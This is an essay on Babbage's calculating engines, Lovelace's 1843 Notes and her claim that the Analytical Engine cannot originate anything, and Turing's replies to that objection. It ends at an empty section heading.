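# Babbage's Analytical Engine and Lovelace's question of whether machines originate anything

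## Babbage's two engines and how they were meant to work

Charles Babbage (1791–1871) was an English mathematician who designed two kinds of mechanical calculating machine. The Difference Engine, which he began in the early 1820s, was to print mathematical tables by repeated addition, and could do no other calculations. The Analytical Engine, which he started to draw in 1834, was to perform any sequence of arithmetical operations that its user specified on punched cards. He finished neither, but the Analytical Engine is the earliest known design for a general-purpose computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, who had translated an article about it and added long notes, wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, treated her remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think, and replied to it. People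 have argued over the remark ever since.

### Tables, errors and repeated addition

Astronomers and navigators of the period worked from printed tables of logarithms, sines and planetary positions. People calculated these by hand, compositors set them in type by hand, and both made mistakes. In July 1822 Babbage wrote to Sir Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, about a friend who had corrected more than five hundred errors in one set of French tables of the sun and moon. Most were printers' errors. Babbage pointed out that they were especially dangerous because two people working independently from the same table would get the same wrong answer.

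The project had begun the year before, when Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of figures for the same table. Dismayed at the discrepancies, Babbage wished aloud that steam had done the work. The historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, accepts the story but doubts that errors motivated Babbage for the next fifty years. Of the five papers Babbage wrote on the engine in 1822, four explore the mathematics it might make possible. The letter to Davy, which emphasizes errors most, sought support for the project. Swade traces the usual emphasis on errors to Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who counted over 3,700 acknowledged mistakes in forty volumes of tables and built his talks around them.

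Babbage used an old method for making tables, the method of differences. He liked to demonstrate it with the formula x² + x + 41, whose values for x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 are 41, 43, 47, 53, 61. Subtracting each value from the next gives the first differences, 2, 4, 6, 8. Subtracting again gives a second difference that is always 2. The table can therefore be extended without multiplying. The next first difference is 8 + 2 = 10, so the next value is 61 + 10 = 71, which is correct for x = 5. The method works for any polynomial, because one of degree n has a constant nth difference, so n additions give each new value. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but a polynomial approximates them closely enough over a short stretch, and the operator then resets the machine for the next stretch.

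The Difference Engine gives each of these quantities a column of wheels, with one wheel for each decimal digit.

| Turns of the machine | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (set by hand) | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

At every turn, the first-difference column adds its number to the value column, and the second-difference column adds its number to the first-difference column. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a lever moves the next wheel up by one. In one trial, Babbage's small model produced thirty values of this formula in two and a half minutes. A friend copying them down kept slightly ahead at first but lost his lead once the numbers reached four figures.

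Babbage used the great French tables made under Gaspard de Prony to show how much human work a machine could replace. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into starting numbers and differences. Sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, then did the additions and subtractions. Babbage proposed to mechanise this last group's work. He estimated that a staff of ninety-six would shrink to twelve, though somebody would still have to choose the formula.

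The government began paying for a full-size engine in 1823. Work stopped ten years later, after a dispute over compensation between Babbage and his engineer, Joseph Clement. Babbage then spent nine years asking ministers for a decision. In November 1842 the government abandoned the engine, citing the expense. In his own account, which his son reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889), Babbage put the public money spent at about £17,000. Between 1846 and 1849 he designed a simpler version, Difference Engine No. 2, which went unbuilt until the Science Museum in London made its calculating section between 1985 and 1991. The builders had to correct some minor errors in the drawings, but they kept to tolerances that nineteenth-century workshops could reach, and the machine works.

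### The Analytical Engine, part by part

Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the idea for the second engine had arisen independently of the first, but Babbage's later account links them. He saw that if gears could carry the result back to the column of the last difference, the machine would tabulate functions that no polynomial matches. He called this the engine eating its own tail. His son, Major-General Henry Babbage, in *The Analytical Engine* (1888), dated the start of this train of thought to early 1833, when the one completed portion of the Difference Engine was assembled, and added that it soon led to the idea of controlling the machine entirely from outside. The two accounts may be compatible. In September 1843 Babbage described the discovery as "a principle of an entirely new order". He seems to have reached this principle through the first engine, though nothing in the principle depends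 on differences.

Every column in the Difference Engine both holds a number and adds to it. A column that adds needs machinery for carrying tens, and a machine with hundreds of these columns would have been slow and very expensive. So Babbage separated the two jobs in the Analytical Engine, as Raúl Rojas (2023) explains in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*. The store only holds numbers, which move to the mill for arithmetic, and the results move back to the store. In Plan 25, the layout of August 1840, the mill is a ring of wheel columns around a large central gear, and the store extends to one side along a toothed rack.

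Babbage's manuscript *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, from December 1837, describes store columns with forty figure wheels each and a further wheel on top for plus or minus. Babbage thought a hundred columns would not make the rack inconveniently long. To multiply, the mill first makes a table of the nine multiples of one number and then selects from it. For 32 times 16, it selects six times 32, which is 192, then one times 32 shifted up a place, which is 320, and adds them to get 512.

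The barrels put these small movements in order. Each is an upright cylinder with about eighty vertical lines of positions for studs, much like the drum of a music box. When the barrel moves forward, the studs on the line facing the mechanism press levers, and each lever starts one movement, such as taking in a number, giving one out, or turning a card. The studs also make the barrel turn to the next line required. One multiplication is a long series of these steps, which the user never has to think about.

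Babbage first planned to put the user's instructions on a barrel too, which would have required moving pegs for every new problem. In 1836 he turned to the punched cards that weavers used to control patterns on the Jacquard loom. A card pushes the levers behind it except where it has holes. Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Variable cards select the columns of the store that supply the numbers and the column that receives the result. Number cards feed in the given quantities. Henry Babbage worked out the full set for (ab + c)d: four number cards, three operation cards, and fourteen more to move numbers and print the answer. All but the number cards could be reused for other values of a, b, c and d, so the engine would in time have "a library of its own".

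The design also let the course of a calculation depend on its results. If the mill subtracted a larger number from a smaller one, the carry would run off the top of the column and move a lever that controlled other parts of the engine. Special "combinatorial" cards could send the operation and variable cards back to an earlier place and set how many times a passage would repeat. A user could therefore have the engine repeat the same few cards until a quantity reached zero.

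Allan Bromley, the historian who first deciphered the drawings, estimated that the Analytical Engine would have stood about fifteen feet high, with a mill six feet across and a store ten to twenty feet long. Its speed is less certain. In 1864 Babbage promised that in one minute it would do sixty additions or multiply two fifty-figure numbers. Rojas calls these projections optimistic and notes that they conflict with estimates in the margins of Babbage's own drafts. Luigi Menabrea, the Italian engineer whose article Lovelace translated, had heard a slower estimate of three minutes to multiply two twenty-figure numbers.

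### A program from August 1837

Babbage wrote more than two dozen short programs for the engine. He headed one of them "No. 1" and dated it 4 August 1837, six years before Lovelace's notes and their much-disputed table for the Bernoulli numbers. Rojas (2023), in *The first computer program*, works through it line by line. It solves a pair of equations, ax + by + c = 0 and a′x + b′y + c′ = 0, for which ordinary algebra gives

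x = (bc′ − b′c) / (b′a − ba′).

For the equations 2x + y − 7 = 0 and x + 3y − 11 = 0, the six coefficients go into the first six columns of the store: V1 = 2, V2 = 1, V3 = −7, V4 = 1, V5 = 3, V6 = −11. Seven operations follow.

| Step | Operation | Result goes to | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V5 × V1 | V7 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 2 | V5 × V3 | V1 | 3 × (−7) = −21 |
| 3 | V2 × V4 | V3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
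| 4 | V2 × V6 | V2 | 1 × (−11) = −11 |
| 5 | V2 − V1 | V4 | −11 − (−21) = 10 |
| 6 | V7 − V3 | V1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 7 | V4 ÷ V1 | V3 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |

So x = 2. The columns are shuffled oddly because a column transfers its number by turning back to zero, so reading it empties it. This frees V1 for the result of step 2. It also means that the 3 on V5 is gone after step 1, although step 2 needs it again, and Babbage relied on the mill to retain a factor it was about to reuse.

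A longer version also finds y. It copies a, b and c into spare columns as they leave the store, puts them back afterwards, and then needs three more operations to get (7 − 4) ÷ 1 = 3. Babbage included no check for zero divisors, so the program would have failed on a pair of parallel lines. He also did all the algebra himself, so the method was complete before any cards were punched, and the engine only had to carry out the steps in order.

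### How general the design was, and why nobody built it

A universal machine can imitate any other digital computer, given the right program and enough storage and time. Turing later rested much of his case on this idea. *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* (Rojas, 2024) examines whether the Analytical Engine qualifies. The obvious gap is that every variable card names a fixed column, so the engine cannot calculate which column to consult next. Modern programs constantly calculate which storage location to consult when they handle lists and tables.

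Rojas shows that a programmer could get around this. If C holds the number of the wanted column, the program subtracts one from C and tests for zero. If the result is zero, it fetches column 1. If not, it subtracts one again, tests again, and fetches column 2 if the result is now zero, and so on through all the columns in use. This is very slow, but it lets the engine imitate a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) with a tape of limited length. Every physical computer also has limited memory.

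The jumps are less certain. Bromley found that the cards could wind back, but he found nothing in the drawings that either provides for skipping forward or rules it out. Rojas proposes joining the ends of each string of cards into a loop, so that winding back far enough reaches a later card. It is also unclear how the engine was to determine how many variable cards belonged to each operation. Combinatorial cards appear in the 1837 manuscript, but Bromley dated an effective system for user control of loops only to 1845, after Plan 25. On balance, the design was universal in principle, though Babbage never wrote down some of the details. None of his programs uses that generality in the way Rojas describes.

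Babbage never seriously tried to build the whole Analytical Engine. Money was part of the reason. After the Difference Engine no government would pay, and Babbage paid for the drawings and experiments himself. He also kept redesigning the machine. A simplification that would have affected about 120 similar parts in the first engine might affect several thousand in the second, so every improvement was worth pursuing. He drew more than twenty ways of performing addition before one satisfied him. Bromley thought this pursuit of speed and economy became an obsession. Late in life Babbage sketched models small enough for a table, which Rojas believes he could certainly have built. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science admired the design but advised against building it because it could not estimate the cost. The success of Difference Engine No. 2 suggests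 that metalworking was not the obstacle, though that engine is much simpler.

### An engine that changes its rule

Babbage had been thinking about machines that depart from their own pattern since 1822. In a letter to the physicist David Brewster that November, he described an engine that would list the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, except that whenever a 2 appeared in the tens place, that number and all later ones would increase by ten. The list then runs 1, 8, 37, 74, 135, 236. He also gave a series in which each second difference is the last digit of the next term, which begins 2, 2, 4, 10, 16, 28, 48, 76. An engine could continue it for ever, but Babbage at first had no formula for, say, the thousandth term and had to work one out later from numbers the rule had generated.

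The best-known version comes in Babbage's *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), a book on natural religion. The reader is to sit in front of a calculating engine and watch a wheel show 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After a few hundred terms most people will feel sure of the rule. After fifty thousand the conviction is almost irresistible, and the engine bears it out all the way to 100,000,001. The next number is 100,010,002. Then come 100,030,003, 100,060,004 and 100,100,005. In the language of differences, the second difference has been zero for a hundred million terms and is now 10,000. This law holds for 2,761 terms and gives way to another, which lasts about 1,430, and then to a third. Nobody has touched the machine. (At ten turns a minute, the speed Babbage supposed in a footnote, the observer would wait nineteen years for the first surprise.)

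Babbage used the example in an argument about God. He thought that a maker whose engine changes its law unaided shows more skill than one who must step in to readjust it each time, and that the same is true of a creator who provided for new species from the beginning. The argument depends on the maker knowing more than the observer. The observer has seen a hundred million confirmations of a rule that was never the true one, while the maker could have predicted the jump from the start, because it follows from the original setting as strictly as every step before it.

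Babbage added that the later changes of law follow just as necessarily from the engine's structure, but that the mathematics of the day could not predict when the more distant ones would occur. The designer, too, would have had to run the engine to find out.

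## What Lovelace's 1843 Notes say the engine can and cannot do

By 1840 Babbage had published almost nothing about the Analytical Engine beyond a short letter to the Brussels academy and the arguments in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. In August of that year he lectured on it in Turin. Luigi Menabrea, then an obscure military engineer and later prime minister of Italy, turned what he heard into an article, which a Geneva journal printed in French in October 1842.

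Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq.* divides mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. The engine was to do the mechanical part. Menabrea wrote twice that the engine is not a thinking being, both times to explain a practical limit. People doing long division guess a digit and correct it if it is wrong. The engine could not guess, so Babbage had to find a direct method. Menabrea's other example is a product that approaches π as it takes in more factors. The engine could keep multiplying indefinitely, but it could not recognise that the product was approaching π. Someone who already knew this would have to supply a card with π on it.

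Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), the daughter of the poet Lord Byron, met Babbage in 1833 and began studying mathematics with the logician Augustus De Morgan in 1840. Rice (2024), in *An Enchantress of Number?*, describes how she came to write the Notes. Late in 1842 the scientist Charles Wheatstone invited her to translate Menabrea's article. When Babbage asked why she had not written a paper of her own, she said the thought had not occurred to her, and he suggested that she add some notes. She spent the first half of 1843 on them, exchanging drafts with Babbage. The seven notes, A to G, fill 41 pages, against 25 for the translation. She signed them with her initials and never published anything else.

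In a footnote to her translation, Lovelace warned readers not to take too literally Menabrea's statement that the engine must exclude trial and guesswork. She wrote that it could sometimes discover, by "feeling about", which of several contingencies had occurred, and then change its course accordingly. She did not dispute his remark that the machine is not a thinking being.

### Operations and the things they act on

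In Note A of her *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace defines "operation" broadly, as anything that changes how two or more things are related. Ordinary notation tends to mix up operations with the things they act on. The 3 in x³, for instance, looks like a quantity but is an instruction to multiply. The engine separates the two physically. Operation cards set the mill to add or multiply, while other cards bring it numbers from the store. Lovelace noted that the operating mechanism could even run with nothing to operate on, though it would produce no result.

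If the operations are separate from the numbers, they might act on other things. Lovelace required that the relations among those things be expressible as operations and that they suit the engine's notation and mechanism. If the relations between pitched sounds met both conditions, for example, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. She gave no worked case, but a modern one is transposition. Numbering the notes of the chromatic scale from 0 for C to 11 for B makes the chord of C major 0, 4, 7. Adding 7 to each number gives 7, 11, 14, the chord of G major. The mill could therefore transpose a tune by addition, without alteration.

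The Difference Engine could not have done this, because it could only repeat addition. Lovelace wrote its whole repertoire as 6(+), meaning six additions. By contrast, she described the Analytical Engine's powers as "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself", so its range would grow only as people learned more mathematics.

### The Bernoulli numbers, step by step

In July 1843 Lovelace told Babbage she wanted to show the engine producing something "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". She chose the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that begins 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30 and appears in the series for many functions. She labelled these four B1, B3, B5 and B7, while modern books call them B2, B4, B6 and B8. She knew of simpler ways to calculate them and said she had picked a complicated one to illustrate the engine's powers.

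The numbers come from the series

x/(eˣ − 1) = 1 − x/2 + B1·x²/2! + B3·x⁴/4! + B5·x⁶/6! + …

Multiplying both sides by (eˣ − 1)/x leaves 1 on the left, so on the right every power of x must have a coefficient of zero. Taking the coefficient of x to the power 2n, and multiplying it by (2n)!, gives Lovelace's working formula:

0 = A0 + A1B1 + A3B3 + A5B5 + … + B(2n−1)

Here A0 = −(1/2)(2n − 1)/(2n + 1) and A1 = 2n/2. A3 is A1 multiplied by (2n − 1)/3 and (2n − 2)/4, and each later A takes two more factors of the same kind. Setting n = 1 gives 0 = −1/6 + B1, so B1 is 1/6. Each later number follows from the ones before it. Lovelace's table is for n = 4, with B1, B3 and B5 already in the store.

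| Operations | Term | With n = 4 | Running total | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | A0 | −7/18 | −7/18 | 3 |
| 8–12 | A1B1 | 4 × 1/6 = 2/3 | 5/18 | 2 |
| 13–23 | A3B3 | 14 × (−1/30) = −7/15 | −17/90 | 1 |
| 13–23 again | A5B5 | 28/3 × 1/42 = 2/9 | 1/30 | 0 |
| 24–25 | Move the answer, add 1 to n | | | |

The terms add up to −7/18 + 2/3 − 7/15 + 2/9 = 1/30. The formula requires this total plus B7 to be zero, so B7 is −1/30.

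Operation 7 is a test that subtracts 1 from n and leaves the result on a column, which then serves as a counter. If the result is zero, B1 is already complete, and the engine either stops or starts again with n = 2. If it is greater than zero, the engine continues. Operations 12 and 23 repeat the test at later stages.

Operations 13 to 23 multiply the last A by its two new factors, multiply the result by the next B, add the product to the running total and take 1 off the counter. The engine goes through them twice for B7, three times for B9, and so on. Lovelace called a repeated group like this a cycle, and programmers now call it a loop. Because the cards can wind back, 25 operation cards are enough to calculate any Bernoulli number, or all of them in succession. To calculate them in succession, the engine repeats the whole calculation, with the shorter loop inside it.

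Some of the columns change with each repetition. Operation 21 has to take its B from the next column each time, and each complete run has to put its answer one column further on. Lovelace said that these changes follow a rule and are "easily provided for", but she did not explain how. She told Babbage in a letter that she had avoided committing herself on whether they would need new cards. Rojas found the same difficulty in the design, where every variable card names a fixed column.

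The printed table also contains a mistake. Operation 4 should divide 2n − 1 by 2n + 1, but the table lists the two columns in the wrong order. The results column in the same row has the correct fraction, so this was probably a slip in copying or typesetting. It would still have mattered, since the engine would have used the columns it was given. With n = 4, A0 becomes −9/14, and the formula then gives 139/630 for B7. An engine that started from the beginning would have gone wrong immediately, with 3/2 for B1. (Lovelace also left the signs of the Bernoulli numbers out of the table, saying that the engine would get them right. As printed, operation 24 simply moves the total across, so the run would end with 1/30.)

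### The "originate" passage in context

Note G opens with the famous passage on whether the engine can originate anything, and the Bernoulli calculation comes later. Lovelace attached the note to Menabrea's statement that the engine does not reflect, but "executes the conceptions of intelligence". So her subject is how the work is divided between the engine and its users.

Lovelace starts by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She says people tend to overrate anything new and interesting, then undervalue it when they find they expected too much. She wanted to prevent both mistakes, but readers can easily miss this if they see only her next sentence, that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

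Lovelace writes that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", which describes both an ability and a limit. Turing later pointed out that she did not write "only". The important words are "know how", because someone who wants the Bernoulli numbers needs to know a series of operations that leads to them, but does not need to know the numbers.

She then says that the engine can "follow analysis" but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Anticipating a truth seems to mean reaching it before anyone has supplied it. Given the formula, the engine could follow it to the thousandth Bernoulli number, but it could not have found the formula, or noticed that the numbers alternate in sign and drawn a general rule from this. Its job is to help people in "making available what we are already acquainted with". Here "what we are already acquainted with"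 must refer to the laws and methods of mathematics and not to every consequence of them, because Note F, as the next part explains, rules out the idea that the engine only gives back what people already know.

In the rest of the paragraph, which gets much less attention, Lovelace wrote that she expected the engine to help science indirectly too. People have to rearrange mathematics before they can put it on cards, and she thought that this would throw "new lights" on the subject and lead them to investigate it more deeply, though she admitted that the idea was "somewhat speculative". Note E has a small example of an idea that the engine prompted her to have. While working out how to write down cycles of cards, she found that she could adapt the notation of the integral calculus, which could also handle cycles whose number of repetitions changes each time.

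She also asked whether the engine could follow analysis in its whole extent, and answered that only building and using it would settle the question to everyone's satisfaction. She was less certain about this than about her claim that the engine could not originate anything. Both judgements concern this one machine, and she made no claim about what every possible machine could do. In Note A she mentions the idea of "a thinking or of a reasoning machine", but only as something that, as far as she knew, nobody had ever proposed as a practical possibility.

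### Three things "originate" can mean

Lovelace never defines "originate", so it helps to separate three meanings, using modern labels. A machine produces a new result if it gives an answer nobody had worked out. It produces a new method if it comes up with a procedure or idea nobody supplied. It has its own purpose if it sets its own problem.

In Note F, Lovelace says the engine can work out formulas that nobody has worked out before, as long as somebody knows the operations. She thought this might be the engine's greatest value. Some quantities took so much labour that calculating them by hand was impractical, and others might be impossible to calculate accurately that way. Her example was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing how other bodies disturb its orbit. When Lovelace compared the published values, only 101 agreed exactly,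 and fourteen differed even in sign. Mistakes in calculation were the most common cause of such disagreements in astronomy, and the engine would remove these mistakes.

Lovelace denies that the engine can devise new methods. This is the plainest meaning of "no power of anticipating", and it agrees with her statement in Note A that human knowledge of analysis limits the engine's powers. The test at operation 7 is not an exception. Its result determines which of two courses the engine takes, but somebody has laid out both beforehand.

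Lovelace does not discuss purposes. She comes closest at the end of Note F, where she remarks that people might invent arbitrary laws, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers they would never otherwise have thought of obtaining. She doubts that this would be of much practical use and calls it "a kind of philosophical amusement". Even in this case, people invent the laws and decide to run them. She may have been too dismissive of the idea. The series that Babbage made up in 1822 left him looking for its general formula, a real mathematical problem. That is close to the indirect help to science that she describes in Note G.

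*Reading Note G*, a close reading of the Notes published in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, treats the music passage as a counterweight to the claim that the engine only assists with what people already know. This reading has some merit, since composing is a standard example of originating. But the two passages are compatible if the engine composes in the same way it calculates. People would supply the laws of harmony, and the engine would work out pieces that follow from them but that nobody had heard before.

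One difficulty with this answer is that the formula for B7 leads to one number, whereas the laws of harmony permit an enormous number of pieces, so something else would have to determine which one the engine produces. If the cards also contained rules for choosing, the engine would still be following orders, but without such rules it is hard to see how it could compose anything. Lovelace does not address this. On balance, her music passage fits her denial that the engine can originate anything, but only if the person who prepares the cards has already done much of what we would normally call composing.

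### Who wrote what

Babbage wrote in his 1864 autobiography that he had suggested several examples, but that Lovelace made the selection and did the algebra herself, except for the Bernoulli numbers. He did that algebra "to save Lady Lovelace the trouble", and she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake" in it. His account leaves open who turned the algebra into a table of operations.

Rojas argues for Babbage from the dates of his programs, which go back to the 1830s. The dates show that Lovelace did not write the first program, but not who wrote the Bernoulli program. Herbert Bruderer, in *Communications of the ACM*, concludes that Babbage probably wrote that too. He relies partly on Swade, who thinks Babbage devised the techniques and examples in the Notes much earlier and supplied or suggested them to Lovelace.

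In *Comment on "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"* (2022), the historian Thomas Misa argues that the archives support Lovelace's authorship of the step-by-step method, though he accepts that "first programmer" is an anachronism. In a letter from July 1843, she describes taking great care over a table and diagram, and says that her husband is inking over her pencil. *Where Code Comes From*, a history column, denies that the Bernoulli table is a program. Some scholars prefer to call it a record of the steps in one run. That describes the layout well, but Lovelace's text also explains the tests and repetitions, which apply to any n.

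The evidence therefore suggests that Babbage did most of the algebra and Lovelace made the table. She would have needed to understand the mathematics to do this, and Dorothy Stein's 1985 biography argued that she did not. Stein's strongest evidence was a set of letters in which Lovelace fails to solve an elementary problem about functions. The letters seemed to date from November 1842, just before she began the translation, but Rice shows that they date from 1840, near the start of her studies with De Morgan. Somebody pencilled "1842" on one of them much later, but De Morgan's reply has the full date. Stein also pointed to a meaningless "cos" in the translation, which came from the French printer's misprint of "cas" ("case"). Babbage, Wheatstone and Turing also missed the error when they read the article. Rice concludes that Lovelace was capable of writing the mathematics in the Notes, but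 does not claim that she wrote all of it alone or that she was a genius.

The historians John Fuegi and Jo Francis rate Lovelace higher. According to *Reading Note G*, they describe her task as one "of almost inconceivable difficulty", because she had to work from incomplete and inconsistent drawings to explain a machine that did not exist. They also think Babbage learned something about his own engine from her. Swade rejects the title of first programmer for her, but he thinks she fully deserves her reputation as a visionary.

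That reputation depends mainly on Note A, where Lovelace's claim to the ideas is strongest. She wrote there that she did not know whether Babbage had ever looked at the engine as a machine for operations in general, but that the idea had "forcibly occurred to ourselves". Babbage read the note before it went to press and asked her not to alter it. He guarded his inventions jealously and would probably have objected if he had thought the idea was his.

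## How Turing answered the objection, 1946 to 1951

Turing began to discuss Lovelace only after the physicist Douglas Hartree (1897–1958) quoted her in a 1949 book. Hartree had set up Britain's first differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with rotating shafts, and had used ENIAC, an early American electronic computer. He was enthusiastic about computing but disliked the phrase "electronic brain", which the newspapers had taken up. On 7 November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do".

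The same day, *The Daily Telegraph* printed interviews with Hartree and Turing, who was then designing a computer, the ACE, at the National Physical Laboratory. Turing predicted that within perhaps thirty years it would be no harder to question the machine than to question a person. Hartree said that the operator would always have to do a great deal of thinking, and that the recent fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* traces the dispute between the two men from these interviews.

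Hartree came across Lovelace's remark later, and in *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949) he quoted it as a firm and concise statement of his own view, that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes him as seemingly the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. But Hartree added that her remark did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex and so begin to learn. He called this a stimulating and exciting question, and said only that the machines built or planned so far did not seem to have the property.

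By then Turing had given his first answer, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He accepted that a computer does only what people instruct it to do, since anything else would be a mistake. He also accepted that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, but he asked whether computers always had to be used that way. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said, adding that the ability to alter its own instructions would give a machine the means to do so.

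Gonçalves argues that Hartree helped to push Turing towards this idea. Turing had talked about machine intelligence since at least December 1945, but the first sign of his interest in machine learning is a letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby in about mid-November 1946, within weeks of the interviews. The timing fits Gonçalves's argument, but the main earlier document is a technical report on the ACE, where one would not expect much about learning, so its absence there proves little. The two men did want different things from computers. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree was thinking of physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was thinking of biology and the mind.

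### The pupil's discoveries

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects that of its maker. He replied that this is like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that the teaching worked, but cannot claim the discoveries without having passed them on to the pupil.

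The cards for Lovelace's Bernoulli table give the machine every operation but not the answer. By Turing's rule, whoever prepares them can therefore claim the method but not the resulting number. Lovelace would have agreed. To deserve more credit than this, a pupil has to find a method that the teacher did not supply. Turing's comparison assumes that a machine could do this, but in 1948 he had very little evidence that one could. His reply therefore justifies crediting machines with new results, but with new methods only if somebody can build a machine that learns.

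### The replies of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator often fails to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections and named the sixth after Lovelace.

Turing began by saying he was "in thorough agreement with Hartree". He said the evidence Lovelace had in 1843 gave her no reason to believe that the engine could think for itself, and that neither she nor Babbage was obliged to claim everything they could have claimed. This is fair to Lovelace, who was writing about one machine. But Turing thought the engine might have had this ability. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any machine that works in separate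 steps, as digital computers do. If some machine of that kind can think for itself, the engine could have imitated it.

Turing guessed that "enough storage" for a machine to play his game well would be no more than 10⁹ binary digits. Each column of Babbage's engine, with forty decimal wheels and a sign, holds about 134 binary digits, so storing 10⁹ would have taken some seven and a half million columns. Babbage was considering a hundred.

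There is also a difficulty of principle. Hartree told a conference in Sydney in August 1951 that machines able to modify their own instructions were a new stage in the subject, and that this ability was the main point of principle Babbage had not foreseen (*Proceedings of Conference on Automatic Computing Machines*, CSIRO, 1952). If a machine learns by altering its instructions, as Turing had said in 1947, an engine that takes its instructions from punched cards seems unable to learn. Universality provides a way round this. The programmer can keep the changeable instructions in the store, coded as numbers, and use a fixed set of cards only to tell the engine how to read and obey them. This would work, but very slowly, like the method Rojas found for consulting a calculated column.

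The argument's main weakness is that it supposes a machine that can originate something, so somebody who believes no machine can do this could accept every step and still hold that belief. In 1951 Turing tried to justify the supposition with the premise that brains are a sort of machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated. He admitted that people could reasonably challenge this, and mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had argued that quantum physics rules out such predictions. If the premise is false, the reply covers none of the three senses of "originate", but if it is true the reply covers them all, at least in outward behaviour, because people find new results, devise new methods and set their own problems.

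Turing established that gears are no obstacle in themselves, which leaves the program in dispute. Lovelace's words "know how to order it" are about programming, and Turing conceded in 1951 that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain.

He next took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that perhaps nobody can, since no one can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. Turing offered this only to parry the objection "for a moment", and he gave no example of a machine doing something new. But he did show that the objection can apply to people too. If originating means starting from nothing, then Lovelace did not originate her notation for cycles, which she adapted from the integral calculus.

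Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, is mostly critical of Turing but supports him on this point. Delacroix argues that people also develop their norms out of earlier norms, and that it is a common mistake to think real autonomy requires an unprecedented beginning. A critic could still make a more modest demand, that the new thing go well beyond anything the teacher supplied. People sometimes manage that, and one would have to examine actual machines to find out whether they can. The reply therefore applies mainly to new methods, where it removes an impossible standard but does not show that any machine meets a reasonable one.

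Turing preferred the version of the objection in which a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could contradict it from experience. Machines surprised him very often. He would hurriedly assume that the voltage at two points was the same, forget the assumption, and then get a result he had not expected.

An obvious objection is that these surprises show only how careless Turing was. He expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative mental act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He thought this led back to an argument he had already dealt with. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had refused to equate a machine with a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing added that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a "creative mental act" whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine.

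Turing is probably right that the observer does the same mental work whatever the source of a surprise, but this damages his own case, because the surprise is then no evidence about the source. A thermometer can surprise people too, and the counting engine in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* would astonish a visitor but not the person who had set it up. The critic also does not have to bring in consciousness, because one can ask who deserves the credit for a result without asking whether the machine feels anything.

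Delacroix calls Turing's reply "a bit quick" and distinguishes two kinds of surprise. One is failing to anticipate something, which happens to everybody all the time. The other makes people reconsider how they understand the world or themselves. Delacroix points out in *What got lost in translation* that even this second kind is a poor guide to originality, since a rainbow can produce it. Delacroix would instead ask for "creative autonomy", the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make something of one's own from them, which a pupil who has mastered long division does not yet have.

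The criticism of surprise seems right, but the proposed replacement is stricter than anything in Lovelace's text. She denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths, and a machine might do that without reinterpreting anyone's expectations. Surprise is at most a sign that a result is new, and an unreliable one. In 1843 the thousandth Bernoulli number would have been new but would have surprised nobody, while the voltage in Turing's circuit surprised him but was probably new only to him.

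His remaining reply holds up best. He suggested that people think machines cannot surprise them because they assume that as soon as a fact is present to the mind, all its consequences are too. They then see no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences". A puzzle from later in the paper illustrates the mistake. Turing asks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The description determines the answer, but most people will have to search before they find 81.

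This answers anyone who thinks a computer's results cannot be new because they are already in its instructions. Lovelace did not think so, and had already granted in Note F that a machine could produce new results. But Turing's point could also extend to methods, because a method can follow from things people already know. Any proof follows from its axioms, so a machine that searched for proofs might find a technique that nobody had given it. Turing did not say this in answering Lovelace, but his proposal for learning machines comes close to it.

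### The child machine

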